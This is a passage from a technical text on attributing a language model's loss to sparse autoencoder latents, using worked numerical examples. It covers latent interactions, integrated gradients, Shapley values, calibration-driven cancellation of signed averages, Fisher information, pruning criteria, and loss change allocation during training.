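But a frozen score describes what would happen if a latent grew while the normalisation stayed fixed, and in a real model the normalisation would change too. Freezing also leaves the softmax nonlinear, so the scores still do not sum to the loss.

### Why single ablations do not add up either

Using exact ablations instead of slopes does not make the scores add up. In the running example without normalisation, the effects of removing each latent alone (+0.773 and −0.074) sum to a rise of 0.698, but removing both together raises the loss by only 0.492.

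The missing 0.206 is an interaction. Writing L(1,2) for the loss with both latents present, L(1) and L(2) for the loss with only one, and L(0) for the loss with neither, the interaction term is

I = L(1,2) − L(1) − L(2) + L(0) = 0.201 − 0.127 − 0.974 + 0.693 = −0.206

(The terms are rounded.) The interaction measures how much the effect of one latent depends on the other. Latent 1 lowers the loss by 0.773 when latent 2 is present and by 0.566 when it isn't. The first figure is larger because latent 2 lowers the margin to where the loss is steeper. Ablating each latent separately measures its effect with the other present, so both measurements include the interaction, whereas ablating the two together counts it once.

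The two latents' effects on the margin add up, so all of the interaction comes from the curvature of cross-entropy. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide for practitioners, most patching effects in real models are also linear and additive in the logits, whereas log-probabilities can saturate. Attributing a difference between logits would therefore often give sums closer to the joint effect, but it would no longer attribute the loss.

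To second order, the Taylor expansion gives the interaction between latents i and j as a_i a_j d_iᵀ H d_j, where H is again the Hessian. In the example this is −0.149, about three quarters of the true value. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n latents, plus triples and larger groups, whose interactions the second-order term does not cover. Arora and colleagues note that a full causal account of n components requires intervening on every subset of them, which takes 2ⁿ forward passes.

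Latents can also interact inside the model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures this in small language models with crosscoders, which are like SAEs except that one set of latents reconstructs the activations of several layers. It defines the interaction in a layer as the error that remains when a sum of functions, each of a single latent, replaces the layer's computation. In a 33-million-parameter model, the latent with the largest effect on an MLP neuron for a given input supplied on average only 30% of the neuron's total input from latents. Keeping just that latent at each neuron recovered 10% of the performance that the full set of latents recovered. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on interactions raised the 10% to 63%. The size of the interactions therefore depends partly on how the latents were trained, although this result concerns MLP layers rather than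 the loss as a whole.

### Integrated gradients

If the slope at the actual activations is unrepresentative, one remedy is to average it over the whole way from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed this as integrated gradients. Let a be the list of all activations and a⁰ the baseline. The score of latent i is

IG_i = (a_i − a_i⁰) × ∫₀¹ ∂L/∂a_i evaluated at a⁰ + α(a − a⁰) dα

All the latents move together along a straight line, from the baseline at α = 0 to their actual values at α = 1.

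Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) be the loss at point α on the line. By the chain rule,

dg/dα = Σ (a_i − a_i⁰) ∂L/∂a_i

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), the loss minus the loss at the baseline. Integrating the right side gives Σ IG_i, so the scores sum to this difference. This still holds for a ReLU network, because g is continuous and kinks at isolated points on the line do not affect the integral.

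In the example with a zero baseline, the slope of the loss with respect to the margin goes from −0.5 at the baseline to −0.182 at the actual activations, and averages −0.328. Latent 1 adds 2 to the margin and scores 2 × (−0.328) = −0.656. Latent 2 subtracts 0.5 and scores +0.164. These scores sum to −0.492, which is the change in loss from the baseline. Each score is 1.8 times that latent's loss contribution, because the two latents share one slope here. In a real model the ratio would vary from latent to latent, so integrated gradients can change the ranking as well as the total.

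Hesse and colleagues prove that, for a homogeneous function of degree k, integrated gradients with a zero baseline equal activation times gradient divided by k, so one backward pass is enough. For other functions, the integral has to be approximated by a sum, and each term takes another forward and backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the actual difference in output, and they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Because completeness requires the scores to add up to that difference, they recommend comparing the two, which takes almost no extra computation.

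Researchers working with SAEs tend to use far fewer steps. Marks and colleagues use 10, and *SCALAR* (2025) uses five to score the connections between latents in successive SAEs. The formula of Sundararajan and colleagues evaluates the slope at the end of each step. In the running example, it gives a total of −0.445 with five steps and −0.468 with ten, compared with the exact −0.492. Evaluating the slope in the middle of each step gives −0.491 with only five. *SCALAR* reports virtually identical connection scores from different random samples of data, but this checks for sampling noise rather than error from using too few steps, which would be much the same in each sample.

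Normalisation can make the error much worse. Suppose the path runs from the zero vector to x just before an RMSNorm whose constant κ is 0.00001, and x has a root mean square of 1. At α = 0.1 the normalised vector already has 99.95% of its final length, so nearly all the change in the loss happens in the first tenth of the path. Five steps starting at α = 0.2 would miss that change and give a total close to zero. The problem is smaller when the SAE's bias and error are held fixed while the latents grow, because x then changes direction as well as length.

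Completeness also doesn't determine the individual shares. Srinivas and Fleuret take a function that equals x_1 + 3x_2 when both inputs are at most 1, 3x_1 + x_2 when both are above 1, and zero otherwise. At (1.5, 1.5) its value is 6, and integrated gradients from zero assign 2.5 to the first input and 3.5 to the second, even though the function is three times as sensitive to the first input as to the second at that point. Activation times gradient gives 4.5 and 1.5, which also sum to 6. The shares differ because integrated gradients include the slopes from the early part of the path, whereas activation times gradient uses only the slopes at the point itself. Activation times gradient is therefore better for measuring the effect of a small change, even when both methods are complete.

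Arora and colleagues cite a stronger warning, a 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues about methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of its scores for each function. The theorem shows that, for some functions, any complete and linear method can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes in its input. Such a method may still work well on a particular language model, but completeness doesn't guarantee that it will.

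### Shapley values

The straight line is one of many paths from the baseline to the full model. Another path switches the latents on one at a time, and each latent's score is the change in loss it causes. These scores are complete for any order, because the changes add up to the total change in loss between the baseline and the full model. In the example, latent 1 scores −0.566 if it is switched on first and −0.773 if it is second. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average the scores over all orders. This splits the interaction term equally between the two latents, giving −0.669 for latent 1 and +0.178 for latent 2.

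Integrated gradients also have a precedent in economics, the Aumann–Shapley method for sharing the cost of a project among its participants. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree sharply. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x_1, x_2) at the point (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Along the straight line from the baseline to this point, x_1 is always the smaller input, so integrated gradients give it all the credit. Shapley values give each input half, because the output is zero unless both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective, but they argue that integrated gradients are the only path method that treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims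 and offers four other sets of axioms that single the method out, though a reader may reject those axioms.

Shapley values require much more computation. There are n! orders of n latents, and evaluating one order takes about n runs of the model. Computing the loss for every subset instead takes 2ⁿ runs, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 active latents. Researchers can sample orders at random, but then the shares are estimates. Many subsets also produce activations unlike any in training, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect this could distort the scores. The same concern applies halfway along the straight line, where every latent has half its usual strength.

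Both methods also depend on the baseline. Take the mean baseline again, with latent 2's average activation still at 1.5 and latent 1's at 0.5. The margin at that baseline is −0.25 and the loss is 0.826, so the total to divide becomes −0.625:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss contribution c_i | −0.365 | +0.091 | −0.274 |
| Single ablation to zero, sign reversed | −0.773 | +0.074 | −0.698 |
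| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | −0.656 | +0.164 | −0.492 |
| Shapley value, zero baseline | −0.669 | +0.178 | −0.492 |
| Integrated gradients, mean baseline | −0.535 | −0.089 | −0.625 |
| Shapley value, mean baseline | −0.533 | −0.092 | −0.625 |

(Totals are computed before rounding.) Changing the baseline reverses the sign of latent 2's score under both methods, as it did for the first-order score. Switching methods changes each score by at most 0.014.

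For image classifiers, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is close to zero, such as a black image, so that the scores can be read as shares of the output. There is no obvious baseline where the loss is close to zero. Setting the latents to zero removes information from the model and normally raises the loss. In the example, the loss at the zero baseline is more than three times the loss being explained. Complete scores therefore divide up the model's improvement over an impaired version of itself, which depends on the choice of baseline.

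## Why the scores cancel when averaged over training data

A loss contribution describes one prediction, so we can judge a latent as a whole by averaging its scores over many tokens. In a well-trained model, this signed average should be close to zero, even for a latent that strongly affects the output. This follows from how training works if the latent is one of the model's own neurons, and it follows for any latent if the model's probabilities match how often each token actually comes next.

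### Neurons at the end of training

Take a neuron in the language model itself, with activation a_i, and suppose that it affects the rest of the model only through its outgoing weights. These form a vector w_i, and the neuron adds a_i w_i to the residual stream. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream at that token, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂a_i = w_i · g and ∂L/∂w_i = a_i g

Multiplying the first derivative by a_i gives the same number as taking the dot product of the second with w_i, so

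c_i = w_i · ∂L/∂w_i

The activation changes from token to token, but the weights do not. Averaging over the training data therefore gives

average c_i = w_i · ∂L̄/∂w_i

where L̄ is the average training loss. (At each token, L has to include the losses on later tokens that the neuron influences through attention, since the training gradient includes them.)

Training adjusts w_i to lower L̄. At a stationary point, the gradient of L̄ with respect to w_i is zero, so the average score is zero too. Strengthening the neuron still lowers the loss on some tokens and raises it on others, but these effects cancel on average. If they didn't, making w_i slightly longer or shorter would lower L̄.

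Developers often add a penalty on large weights, such as (λ/2)‖w_i‖². (This λ is unrelated to the one in the SAE's loss.) The stationary point is then where ∂L̄/∂w_i + λw_i = 0, which makes the average score −λ‖w_i‖². It is negative because the penalty keeps the weights shorter than the prediction loss alone would. Ranking neurons by their signed average would then only rank them by the length of their outgoing weights. (AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, shrinks the weights in a separate step, so the leftover also depends on the typical size of the gradients.)

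*Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) reports this kind of cancellation in image networks. The paper describes two ways to score a filter. Both multiply each of its weights by that weight's gradient, but one squares the products before adding them, while the other adds them first and squares the total. With large groups of weights, adding first gave scores that correlated very poorly with the effect of removing the filter. The paper attributes this to average gradients approaching zero as training converges.

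### Latents of an SAE fitted afterwards

The argument doesn't transfer directly to an SAE's latents. The average score of a latent is

average c_i = d_i · average of a_i ∇L(x)

For a neuron, the averaged vector on the right is the gradient for weights that training adjusted. But d_i is not a parameter of the language model. It was fitted after the model was trained, using a loss that does not involve the next token, so neither round of training pushed this average towards zero.

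The scores may still approximately cancel. Strengthening a ReLU latent by 1% on every token has the same effect as adding one neuron to the model, with the latent's SAE encoder weights as its input weights and 0.01 d_i as its output weights. If such a neuron would noticeably lower the loss, training might already have found it or something close to it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) similarly assumes that a base model, which has been trained only on next-token prediction, could not easily learn a change to its output that would reduce its loss by much. The paper considers this plausible and cites partial theoretical support, but it remains an assumption. The number of neurons in a model is also limited, and using them in other ways may lower the loss more.

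### When next tokens follow the model's own predictions

The second result applies to every latent and doesn't require a stationary point. Suppose that in some context each token y comes next with exactly the probability p_y that the model gave it. The expected derivative of the loss is then

Σ p_y ∂(−ln p_y)/∂a_i = −Σ ∂p_y/∂a_i = −∂(Σ p_y)/∂a_i = 0

In the expected gradient, the weight p_y cancels the 1/p_y from differentiating the logarithm, which leaves the sum of the derivatives of the probabilities. That sum is zero because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the value of a_i. The context fixes a_i, so multiplying the gradient by it leaves the expected score at zero.

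In the running example, the model gives its favoured token a probability of 0.818. Until now that token was also the correct one, but the other token should come next 18.2% of the time. When it does, the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is +0.818 instead of −0.182, and the scores change accordingly:

| Next token | Probability | Latent 1 | Latent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The favoured token | 0.818 | −0.365 | +0.091 |
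| The other token | 0.182 | +1.635 | −0.409 |
| Expected score | | 0 | 0 |

For latent 1, the two outcomes contribute −0.298 and +0.298. The latent usually helps a little and occasionally hurts a lot.

The proof doesn't depend on what the latent represents or how good the model is. The scores would cancel even in a network with random weights, if the tokens came from its own output distribution. Using a different baseline doesn't prevent the cancellation, because a_i − a_i⁰ is also constant within a context.

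The effects of actual ablations do not cancel, because only their first-order part averages to zero. Removing latent 1 raises the loss by 0.773 if the favoured token comes next and lowers it by 1.227 if the other one does, for an average rise of 0.408.

### What the signed average measures

Now let r_y be the actual frequency with which token y follows this context. Since the expected derivative under the model's own probabilities is zero, we can subtract it from the real one, which leaves

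expected c_i = −a_i Σ (r_y − p_y) ∂ln p_y/∂a_i

The expected score thus depends on the gap between the actual frequencies and the model's probabilities, and on whether the latent shifts the prediction along that gap. For latent 1, it reduces to 2 × (0.818 − r), where r is the actual frequency of the favoured token. If r is 0.75, the expected score is +0.135, because the model is overconfident and latent 1 raises the favoured token's probability too much. If r is 0.9, the expected score is −0.165. If r is 0.818, it is zero, even though removing latent 1 would cut the favoured token's probability from 0.818 to 0.378.

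A model is calibrated if events it assigns a probability of 0.8 happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The signed average measures miscalibration along a latent, not how much the model uses the latent. It can be zero even when individual predictions are wrong, because the model may be overconfident in some contexts and underconfident in others where the latent is equally active.

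Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) similarly connect calibration to the slope of the loss in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They multiply the probability of every response above a certain threshold by a factor s and renormalise. The size of the loss's derivative with respect to s at s = 1 equals the gap between the total probability the model gives these responses and how often they occur. They argue that if the derivative is nonzero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to approximate that rescaling should end up with a small gap. The score c_i is also a derivative with respect to a multiplier, but the multiplier is applied to a latent instead of a group of responses.

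A signed average also contains sampling noise. When the predictions are calibrated, latent 1's scores have a standard deviation of 0.772 nats, so their average over 10,000 independent tokens would typically differ from zero by about 0.008 nats, and a smaller difference is not evidence of miscalibration.

### KL divergence and Fisher information

To measure how much the model uses a latent, we can ask how far its output distribution moves when the latent is gone. If p is the original distribution and q the distribution after ablation, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

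KL(p‖q) = Σ p_y ln(p_y/q_y)

The KL divergence is zero if p and q are identical and positive otherwise. The logarithm is the rise in the loss on token y when q replaces p, so the KL divergence is the expected rise in loss if next tokens follow p. For latent 1 it is 0.408 nats, the average ablation effect calculated above.

The scores provide an estimate of it. Put the multiplier α back on latent i, and consider the KL divergence between the normal output and the output at α. At α = 1 it is zero, and its slope is the expected score, which is also zero. The second derivative is therefore the first term that matters. Writing derivatives with respect to α as p_y′ and p_y″, the second derivative of −ln p_y is

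(p_y′/p_y)² − p_y″/p_y

At α = 1 the first part is c_i². When we average over the model's predictions, the second part becomes −Σ p_y″, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. Ablation is a step from α = 1 to α = 0, so to second order

KL from zero ablation ≈ ½ E[c_i²]

where E is the average over the model's own predictions. For latent 1 this is ½(0.818 × 0.365² + 0.182 × 1.635²) = 0.298, compared with the exact 0.408. The estimate is too low because the probabilities respond most strongly near a margin of zero, which the ablation crosses on its way from 1.5 to −0.5. For latent 2, the estimate of 0.019 is slightly above the exact 0.017.

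The Fisher information of a latent, F_i, is the average of (∂L/∂a_i)² over the model's own predictions. It measures how strongly a small change in a_i alters the output distribution. Multiplying F_i by a_i² gives E[c_i²]. In the example, F_1 is p(1 − p) = 0.149. For the whole activation vector, the Fisher information is a matrix G, and F_i = d_iᵀ G d_i.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tested the matrix version of this approximation on small changes to activations. The test covered 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, from 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. Picozzi's test on 303 ablations is harder, because setting a latent to zero is often a much larger change.

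An exact average over the model's predictions would need a gradient for every token in the vocabulary, so researchers either sample tokens from the model or use the tokens that actually came next. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) use the actual tokens in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They average the products of loss gradients over up to eight positions in each of 1,000 text sequences to find the directions to which the loss is most sensitive. *Task-Aware Hybrid QUBO Optimization for Structured Neural Network Pruning* (2026) points out that squared gradients on real labels, called the empirical Fisher, are only a proxy for the Fisher information. The two agree if the model's probabilities are right. If the favoured token in the example actually came next 90% of the time, half the mean squared score on real text would be 0.194 instead of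 0.298, even though the model and the latent are the same.

### Second derivatives, absolute values and squares

Pruning researchers knew early on that the average vanishes. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla wanted to delete individual weights with little effect on the error. They trained the network to a minimum first so they could drop the first-order term of the Taylor expansion, and they ignored interactions between weights. This left half the second derivative times the squared weight as the estimated change in error from deleting a weight. These second derivatives cannot be negative at a minimum of the error, so the estimated change is never a decrease.

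*Optimal Brain Damage* tested this on a network with 2,578 free parameters that read handwritten digits. The sum of the individual estimates predicted the rise in error well for about the first 800 deletions, after which the interactions and higher-order terms became too large to ignore. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) later used all the second derivatives, including those for pairs of weights, and reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights.

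In their 2016 paper, Molchanov and colleagues kept the first-order term but took its absolute value. They argued that activation times gradient averages to zero after enough training but still varies around zero, and that this variation is informative. If the product is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, its average absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ.

The normality assumption is doubtful for language models. In the example, latent 1's mean absolute score is 0.77 times its standard deviation, close to the 0.8 expected for a normal distribution. But if the model gave its most likely token a probability of 0.99, the ratio would be only 0.2, because nearly all the scores would be tiny and a few would be very large. Rankings of latents by mean absolute score and by mean squared score can therefore differ.

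In the same paper, Molchanov and colleagues measured how removing each feature map of an image network individually changed the loss, then removed the maps in order of that change without retraining. Ranking by the absolute change preserved accuracy better than ranking by the signed change, which favours removing maps whose individual removal lowers the loss. They suggest that large changes in either direction make the network unstable as they accumulate.

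They also compared the scores that need less computation with this absolute ranking. Within layers of a network trained to recognise birds, the rank correlation was 0.73 for absolute activation times gradient and 0.59 for Optimal Brain Damage. In another network, trained on the larger ImageNet dataset, both correlations were 0.58. The absolute score was also less comparable between layers until they normalised it. Before that, its correlation across all layers of the bird network was only 0.14.

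*Faster Gaze Prediction With Dense Networks and Fisher Pruning* (Theis, Korshunova and colleagues, 2018) derives half the mean squared score as an estimate of the rise in loss from pruning networks that predict where people will look in an image. The derivation starts from the same expansion as Optimal Brain Damage, but replaces the second derivative with the average squared first derivative, which is valid if the model's distribution is close to that of the data. The paper also derives the formula from the KL divergence. This second derivation does not require the two distributions to match, although using real labels for the average is still an approximation. Adding the first-order term made the pruning worse. Squared and absolute scores performed equally well when neither method took the amount of computation into account.

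Squaring thus recovers approximately the same quantity that Optimal Brain Damage gets from second derivatives. *Group Fisher Pruning for Practical Network Compression* (2021) describes the two terms of the expansion as the mean and the variance of the gradient across examples, with the mean close to zero. In the running example, the different averages over the model's predictions are:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 |
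|---|---|---|
| Signed average | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.597 | 0.149 |
| Root mean square | 0.772 | 0.193 |
| Half the mean square | 0.298 | 0.019 |
| Exact KL divergence from ablation | 0.408 | 0.017 |

Latent 1 scores 4 times as high as latent 2 by mean absolute value and 16 times as high by mean square, because squaring gives much more weight to large scores, even rare ones. Suppose one latent scores ±1 on 1% of tokens and zero elsewhere, while another scores ±0.02 on every token. The second has twice the mean absolute value of the first, but the first has 25 times the mean square of the second. The mean square is better for estimating how much an ablation changes the output distribution, while the mean absolute value estimates the typical size of the change in loss on a token. Neither measure distinguishes a latent that consistently helps from one that consistently harms.

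To avoid cancellation between tokens, the absolute value or square has to come before any averaging. Molchanov and colleagues averaged each feature map's products over all positions in an image before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative values within the image could still cancel. Averaging over a whole text first would have the same effect in a language model.

### Averages over chosen tokens

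Signed averages over a subset of tokens can still be informative, depending on how the tokens are chosen. If the model is calibrated in every context and we choose contexts without looking at the next token, such as all positions inside quotation marks, the expected score in each context is zero, so the expected average is also zero. A clearly nonzero average on French text, for example, would suggest that the model is miscalibrated there.

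The scores need not average to zero when cases are selected by the next token. In the example, latent 1 averages −0.365 over the cases where the favoured token comes next, and +1.635 over the others. The negative average means that the latent promotes the favoured token, but not that it lowers the loss overall. If the model is calibrated, the average scores for all next tokens, weighted by how often each token occurs, must still sum to zero.

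A latent that helps predict commas therefore has to make some other predictions worse in the contexts where it is active. A researcher who looks only at positions followed by a comma will see the benefit but miss this harm. Selecting the predictions that the model got right creates a similar bias, because latents that supported its top prediction will tend to look helpful. Comparing two completions of the same prompt also selects by outcome, so it can avoid the cancellation.

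### Why the cancellation is not exact

The result for neurons applies to averages over the whole training set and requires the model to be at a stationary point, though its probabilities can be inaccurate. The result for latents holds even away from a stationary point, but it requires accurate probabilities, at least on average along the latent. Real models satisfy both conditions only approximately.

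Developers often stop training while the loss is still falling, so the gradient for w_i is small but not zero. The remaining average score shows whether lengthening or shortening w_i would lower the loss, which matters when comparing checkpoints. Molchanov and colleagues (2019) also point out that small-batch noise, limited data and saddle points (stationary points that are not minima) leave some neurons whose removal would lower the loss.

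A model with limited capacity can reach a stationary point and still be miscalibrated in particular contexts. It may lack the neurons to tell two kinds of context apart, so it gives both the same intermediate probability. Its errors then cancel across the two but not within either, so a latent that is active in only one of them will have a nonzero signed average. Nakkiran and colleagues note that their theory similarly requires the model to be close to optimal on each test dataset separately, not just on its training data as a whole.

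A zero gradient on the training data does not imply that the scores average to zero on held-out text. A model that has memorised part of its training data may be too confident on new text, and latents that raise the probability of the tokens it already considers most likely will then tend to have positive average scores. On the memorised text, the correct token has a probability close to 1, so all the scores will usually be tiny. These tiny scores are little evidence of how much the model uses the latents elsewhere.

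Further training and unfamiliar text can break calibration more severely. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and compared the share of the largest group with how often it was correct. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Models tuned to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. These tests measure calibration on whole answers or multiple-choice options, not along any particular latent.

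Scores also cancel in expectation on text sampled from the model, because each token comes from the distribution that predicted it. This holds even when the text has drifted away from human writing, so the cancellation cannot reveal the drift. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) study whether the entropy of a model's generated text matches its loss on human text. They cite earlier findings that entropy per step rises as generations get longer, so the two do not match.

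## Attributing the fall of the loss during training

A loss contribution describes a model at one moment, but the loss falls over many thousands of training steps. To find out what lowered it, we need to know how the latents and the rest of the network changed during training, and activation times gradient contains no information about those changes.

### The chain rule for a change in loss

Take one prediction in a fixed text and follow its loss L as training proceeds. L depends on the latents' activations a_i and on everything else, which we can collect in a list φ: the parameters of the later layers, the activations at other token positions, and the SAE's bias and error. Suppose for now that the same decoder directions serve throughout training. If t is training time, the chain rule gives

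dL/dt = Σ (∂L/∂a_i)(da_i/dt) + (∂L/∂φ) · (dφ/dt)

Latent i's share of the change in loss is the gradient times the change in its activation. A latent whose activation stays the same has a share of zero, even if its activation and gradient are large. The φ term can also be large, because later layers may learn to make better use of a latent that has not changed.

Computing c_i at two checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different points in training) and subtracting does not give this share. By the product rule,

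dc_i/dt = (∂L/∂a_i)(da_i/dt) + a_i × d(∂L/∂a_i)/dt

Only the part containing da_i/dt contributes to the change in loss. The rest comes from a change in how sensitive the loss is to the latent.

Suppose the running example had an earlier checkpoint where both activations were 1 and the margin was 0.5a_1 − 0.5a_2, so the margin was 0 and the loss was 0.693. Since then, latent 1's activation has doubled to 2, and the later layers have doubled its weight in the margin to 1. Latent 2's activation and weight have not changed. The margin is now the usual 1.5 and the loss is 0.201, a fall of 0.492.

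| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Later layers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score c_i, earlier checkpoint | −0.250 | +0.250 | | 0 |
| Score c_i, later checkpoint | −0.365 | +0.091 | | −0.274 |
| Difference between the scores | −0.115 | −0.159 | | −0.274 |
| Share of the change in loss | −0.246 | 0 | −0.246 | −0.492 |

Latent 2's score fell only because the model became more confident, which made the loss less sensitive to the margin. Subtracting the scores would still give latent 2 more credit than latent 1.

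The values in the last row come from integrating the chain rule over training, assuming that the activation and the weight grew steadily and at the same time. If the activation had doubled before the weight started to change, latent 1's share would be −0.219 and the later layers' share −0.273. The total is −0.492 on any path, but the shares depend on the order in which the activation and the weight changed, so they can't be computed from the start and end of training alone.

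Averaging the scores over training data before subtracting would make the difference even less informative. Signed averages are close to zero in a well-trained model, so subtracting an early average from a late one would mostly leave the early average with its sign reversed.

### Loss Change Allocation

The split between latents and later layers disappears if we attribute the loss to the model's parameters, since these completely determine the loss on a fixed set of data. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, divide the fall in training loss among individual parameters in this way and call the method Loss Change Allocation. If θ is the list of all parameters, then

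L(θ_T) − L(θ_0) = ∫ ∇L(θ) · dθ

where the integral follows the optimiser's path from the initial parameters θ_0 to the final ones θ_T. For one training step, the share of parameter j is approximately

A_j = ∂L/∂θ_j × (change in θ_j)

A negative share means that the parameter's movement lowered the loss. The share is zero if the parameter doesn't move, however large its gradient, or if it moves while its gradient is zero. The gradient is for the loss on the whole training set, but each optimiser step is based on a small batch of examples, so parameters often move in a direction that raises the loss on the whole set.

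The formula for A_j becomes exact as the steps shrink. For a step Δθ, the leading error is ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ, where H is now the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the parameters. If a step is split into two equal steps, each has a quarter of the original error, so the total error is halved. Suppose a single parameter, a bias on the correct token's logit, raises the margin from 0 to 1.5. The true change in loss is −0.492. The formula gives −0.750 with one step and −0.516 with ten equal steps.

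Real optimiser steps are much too large for the first-order shares to add up to the actual fall in loss. Lan and colleagues trained small image classifiers in nine combinations of dataset, network and optimiser settings, and the shares overstated the total fall by 75% to 4,250%. The average error per iteration was at most 0.114, but the errors accumulated because the loss mostly curves upwards along the path.

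When a weight oscillates, the first-order formula can give a fall in the loss that never took place. In a valley with loss ½hθ², a step from θ to −θ leaves the loss unchanged, but the formula gives a fall of 2hθ². If the weight keeps bouncing between the two walls of the valley, these false falls add up to a large total. In a residual network trained to classify CIFAR-10 images, weights reversed direction every 6.7 iterations on average.

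To correct the error, Lan and colleagues use Simpson's rule, which averages the gradients at the start, midpoint and end of each step with weights 1, 4 and 1. In the valley, these gradients cancel and give the correct change of zero. In the margin example, one step gives −0.491. They subdivide any step whose error is still above 0.001, which brought the total to within 0.3% of the actual fall in all nine cases. But the method requires gradients over the whole training set at several points in every iteration, so it is considerably slower than training.

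In a typical iteration, only 50% to 58% of the parameters with a nonzero share helped lower the loss. In the CIFAR-10 residual network trained with stochastic gradient descent, the first and last layers raised the loss on balance over the full run. Freezing the last layer at its random initial values improved the final loss, but freezing the first layer did not, because the other layers then helped less. A layer's share therefore doesn't reliably predict how freezing that layer would affect training.

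### Directions and single examples

An individual weight can be as hard to interpret as a single coordinate of the residual stream, and a total over the training set hides examples that the model learns at different times. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, address both problems with a variant called POLCA (Projection-Oriented Loss Change Allocation). It scores a single token s along a direction u in parameter space. To first order, the score between checkpoints t and t + 1 is

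(u · ∇L_s(θ_t)) × (u · (θ_{t+1} − θ_t))

where L_s is the loss on that token. This is the gradient along u times the movement along u.

Kangaslahti and colleagues choose the directions by computing the Hessian at regular intervals during training and taking its top eigenvector, the direction in which the loss curves most. Each new direction has to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. High curvature makes a first-order formula less reliable, so they add a second-order term, ½λ(u · (θ_{t+1} − θ_t))², where λ is the curvature of the token's loss along u. Computing λ for every token would take too long, so they rescale the curvature for the whole dataset by how much the token's gradient along u changed, relative to the dataset's gradient.

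POLCA measures movement along a few dozen directions, which cover only a small part of a space with millions of dimensions. It leaves out movement outside those directions, so its scores may not add up to the change in loss. Loss Change Allocation's scores do add up to it when the steps are fine enough.

The first experiment used a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add two three-digit numbers. Kangaslahti and colleagues added up each token's POLCA scores over training to get one curve per direction, and grouped tokens with similar curves. They wanted to see whether any group isolated carrying, where a digit of the answer depends on a 1 carried from the column to its right. They also counted groups with a hidden breakthrough, meaning their curves bent most sharply after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off.

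| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carries in any group | Share of groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each token | 0.514 | 0 |
| Squared gradient along the Hessian directions | 0.664 | 0.284 |
| Loss Change Allocation on 50 large weights | 0.792 | 0.019 |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 0.031 |
| POLCA, first-order term only | 0.948 | 0.307 |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.355 |

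The plain loss curves separated the digit positions but not the carries. Part of POLCA's advantage is that it has more chances to isolate the carries, since the loss gives one set of groups and 50 directions give up to 50. Random directions give the same number of chances and reach 0.902, so most of the improvement in isolating carries doesn't depend on the Hessian. Finding hidden breakthroughs does seem to depend on it, since they rarely appear along random directions. The second-order term adds little to either measure.

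The squared gradient uses the same directions as POLCA but leaves out how far the parameters moved. Its purest group contains 66% carries, compared with 95% for first-order POLCA. Squaring also discards the gradient's sign, so leaving out movement may not explain the whole difference. The comparison is less fair to Loss Change Allocation, because it uses only 50 of the 9 million individual weights.

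In the second experiment, a 40-million-parameter model learned to predict text from English Wikipedia. Of the 30 directions, Kangaslahti and colleagues dropped four along which the average loss rose. For 22 of the remaining 26, at least one group of tokens had a simple description in terms of parts of speech. One group contained the words "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause. Along another direction, the loss on appositives (noun phrases that rename the noun before them) moved opposite to the loss on similar phrases, such as items in a list.

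These results are harder to judge than the arithmetic ones. There is no ground truth for which skills the model learned, and the comparison with random directions covers only the arithmetic model. A group's description also needs to fit only 70% of its tokens.

### Matching latents across checkpoints

POLCA and Loss Change Allocation attribute changes in the loss to parameters rather than latents. To follow latents through training, researchers have to match them between checkpoints, but SAEs trained separately on each checkpoint learn separate sets of latents. A crosscoder can avoid this problem by using one set of latents to reconstruct the activations of all the checkpoints.

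Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. The encoder reads the activations that all 32 checkpoints produce on the same token and computes one activation a_i for each latent. Each checkpoint k has its own decoder directions, bias and error:

x_k = Σ a_i d_{i,k} + b_k + ε_k

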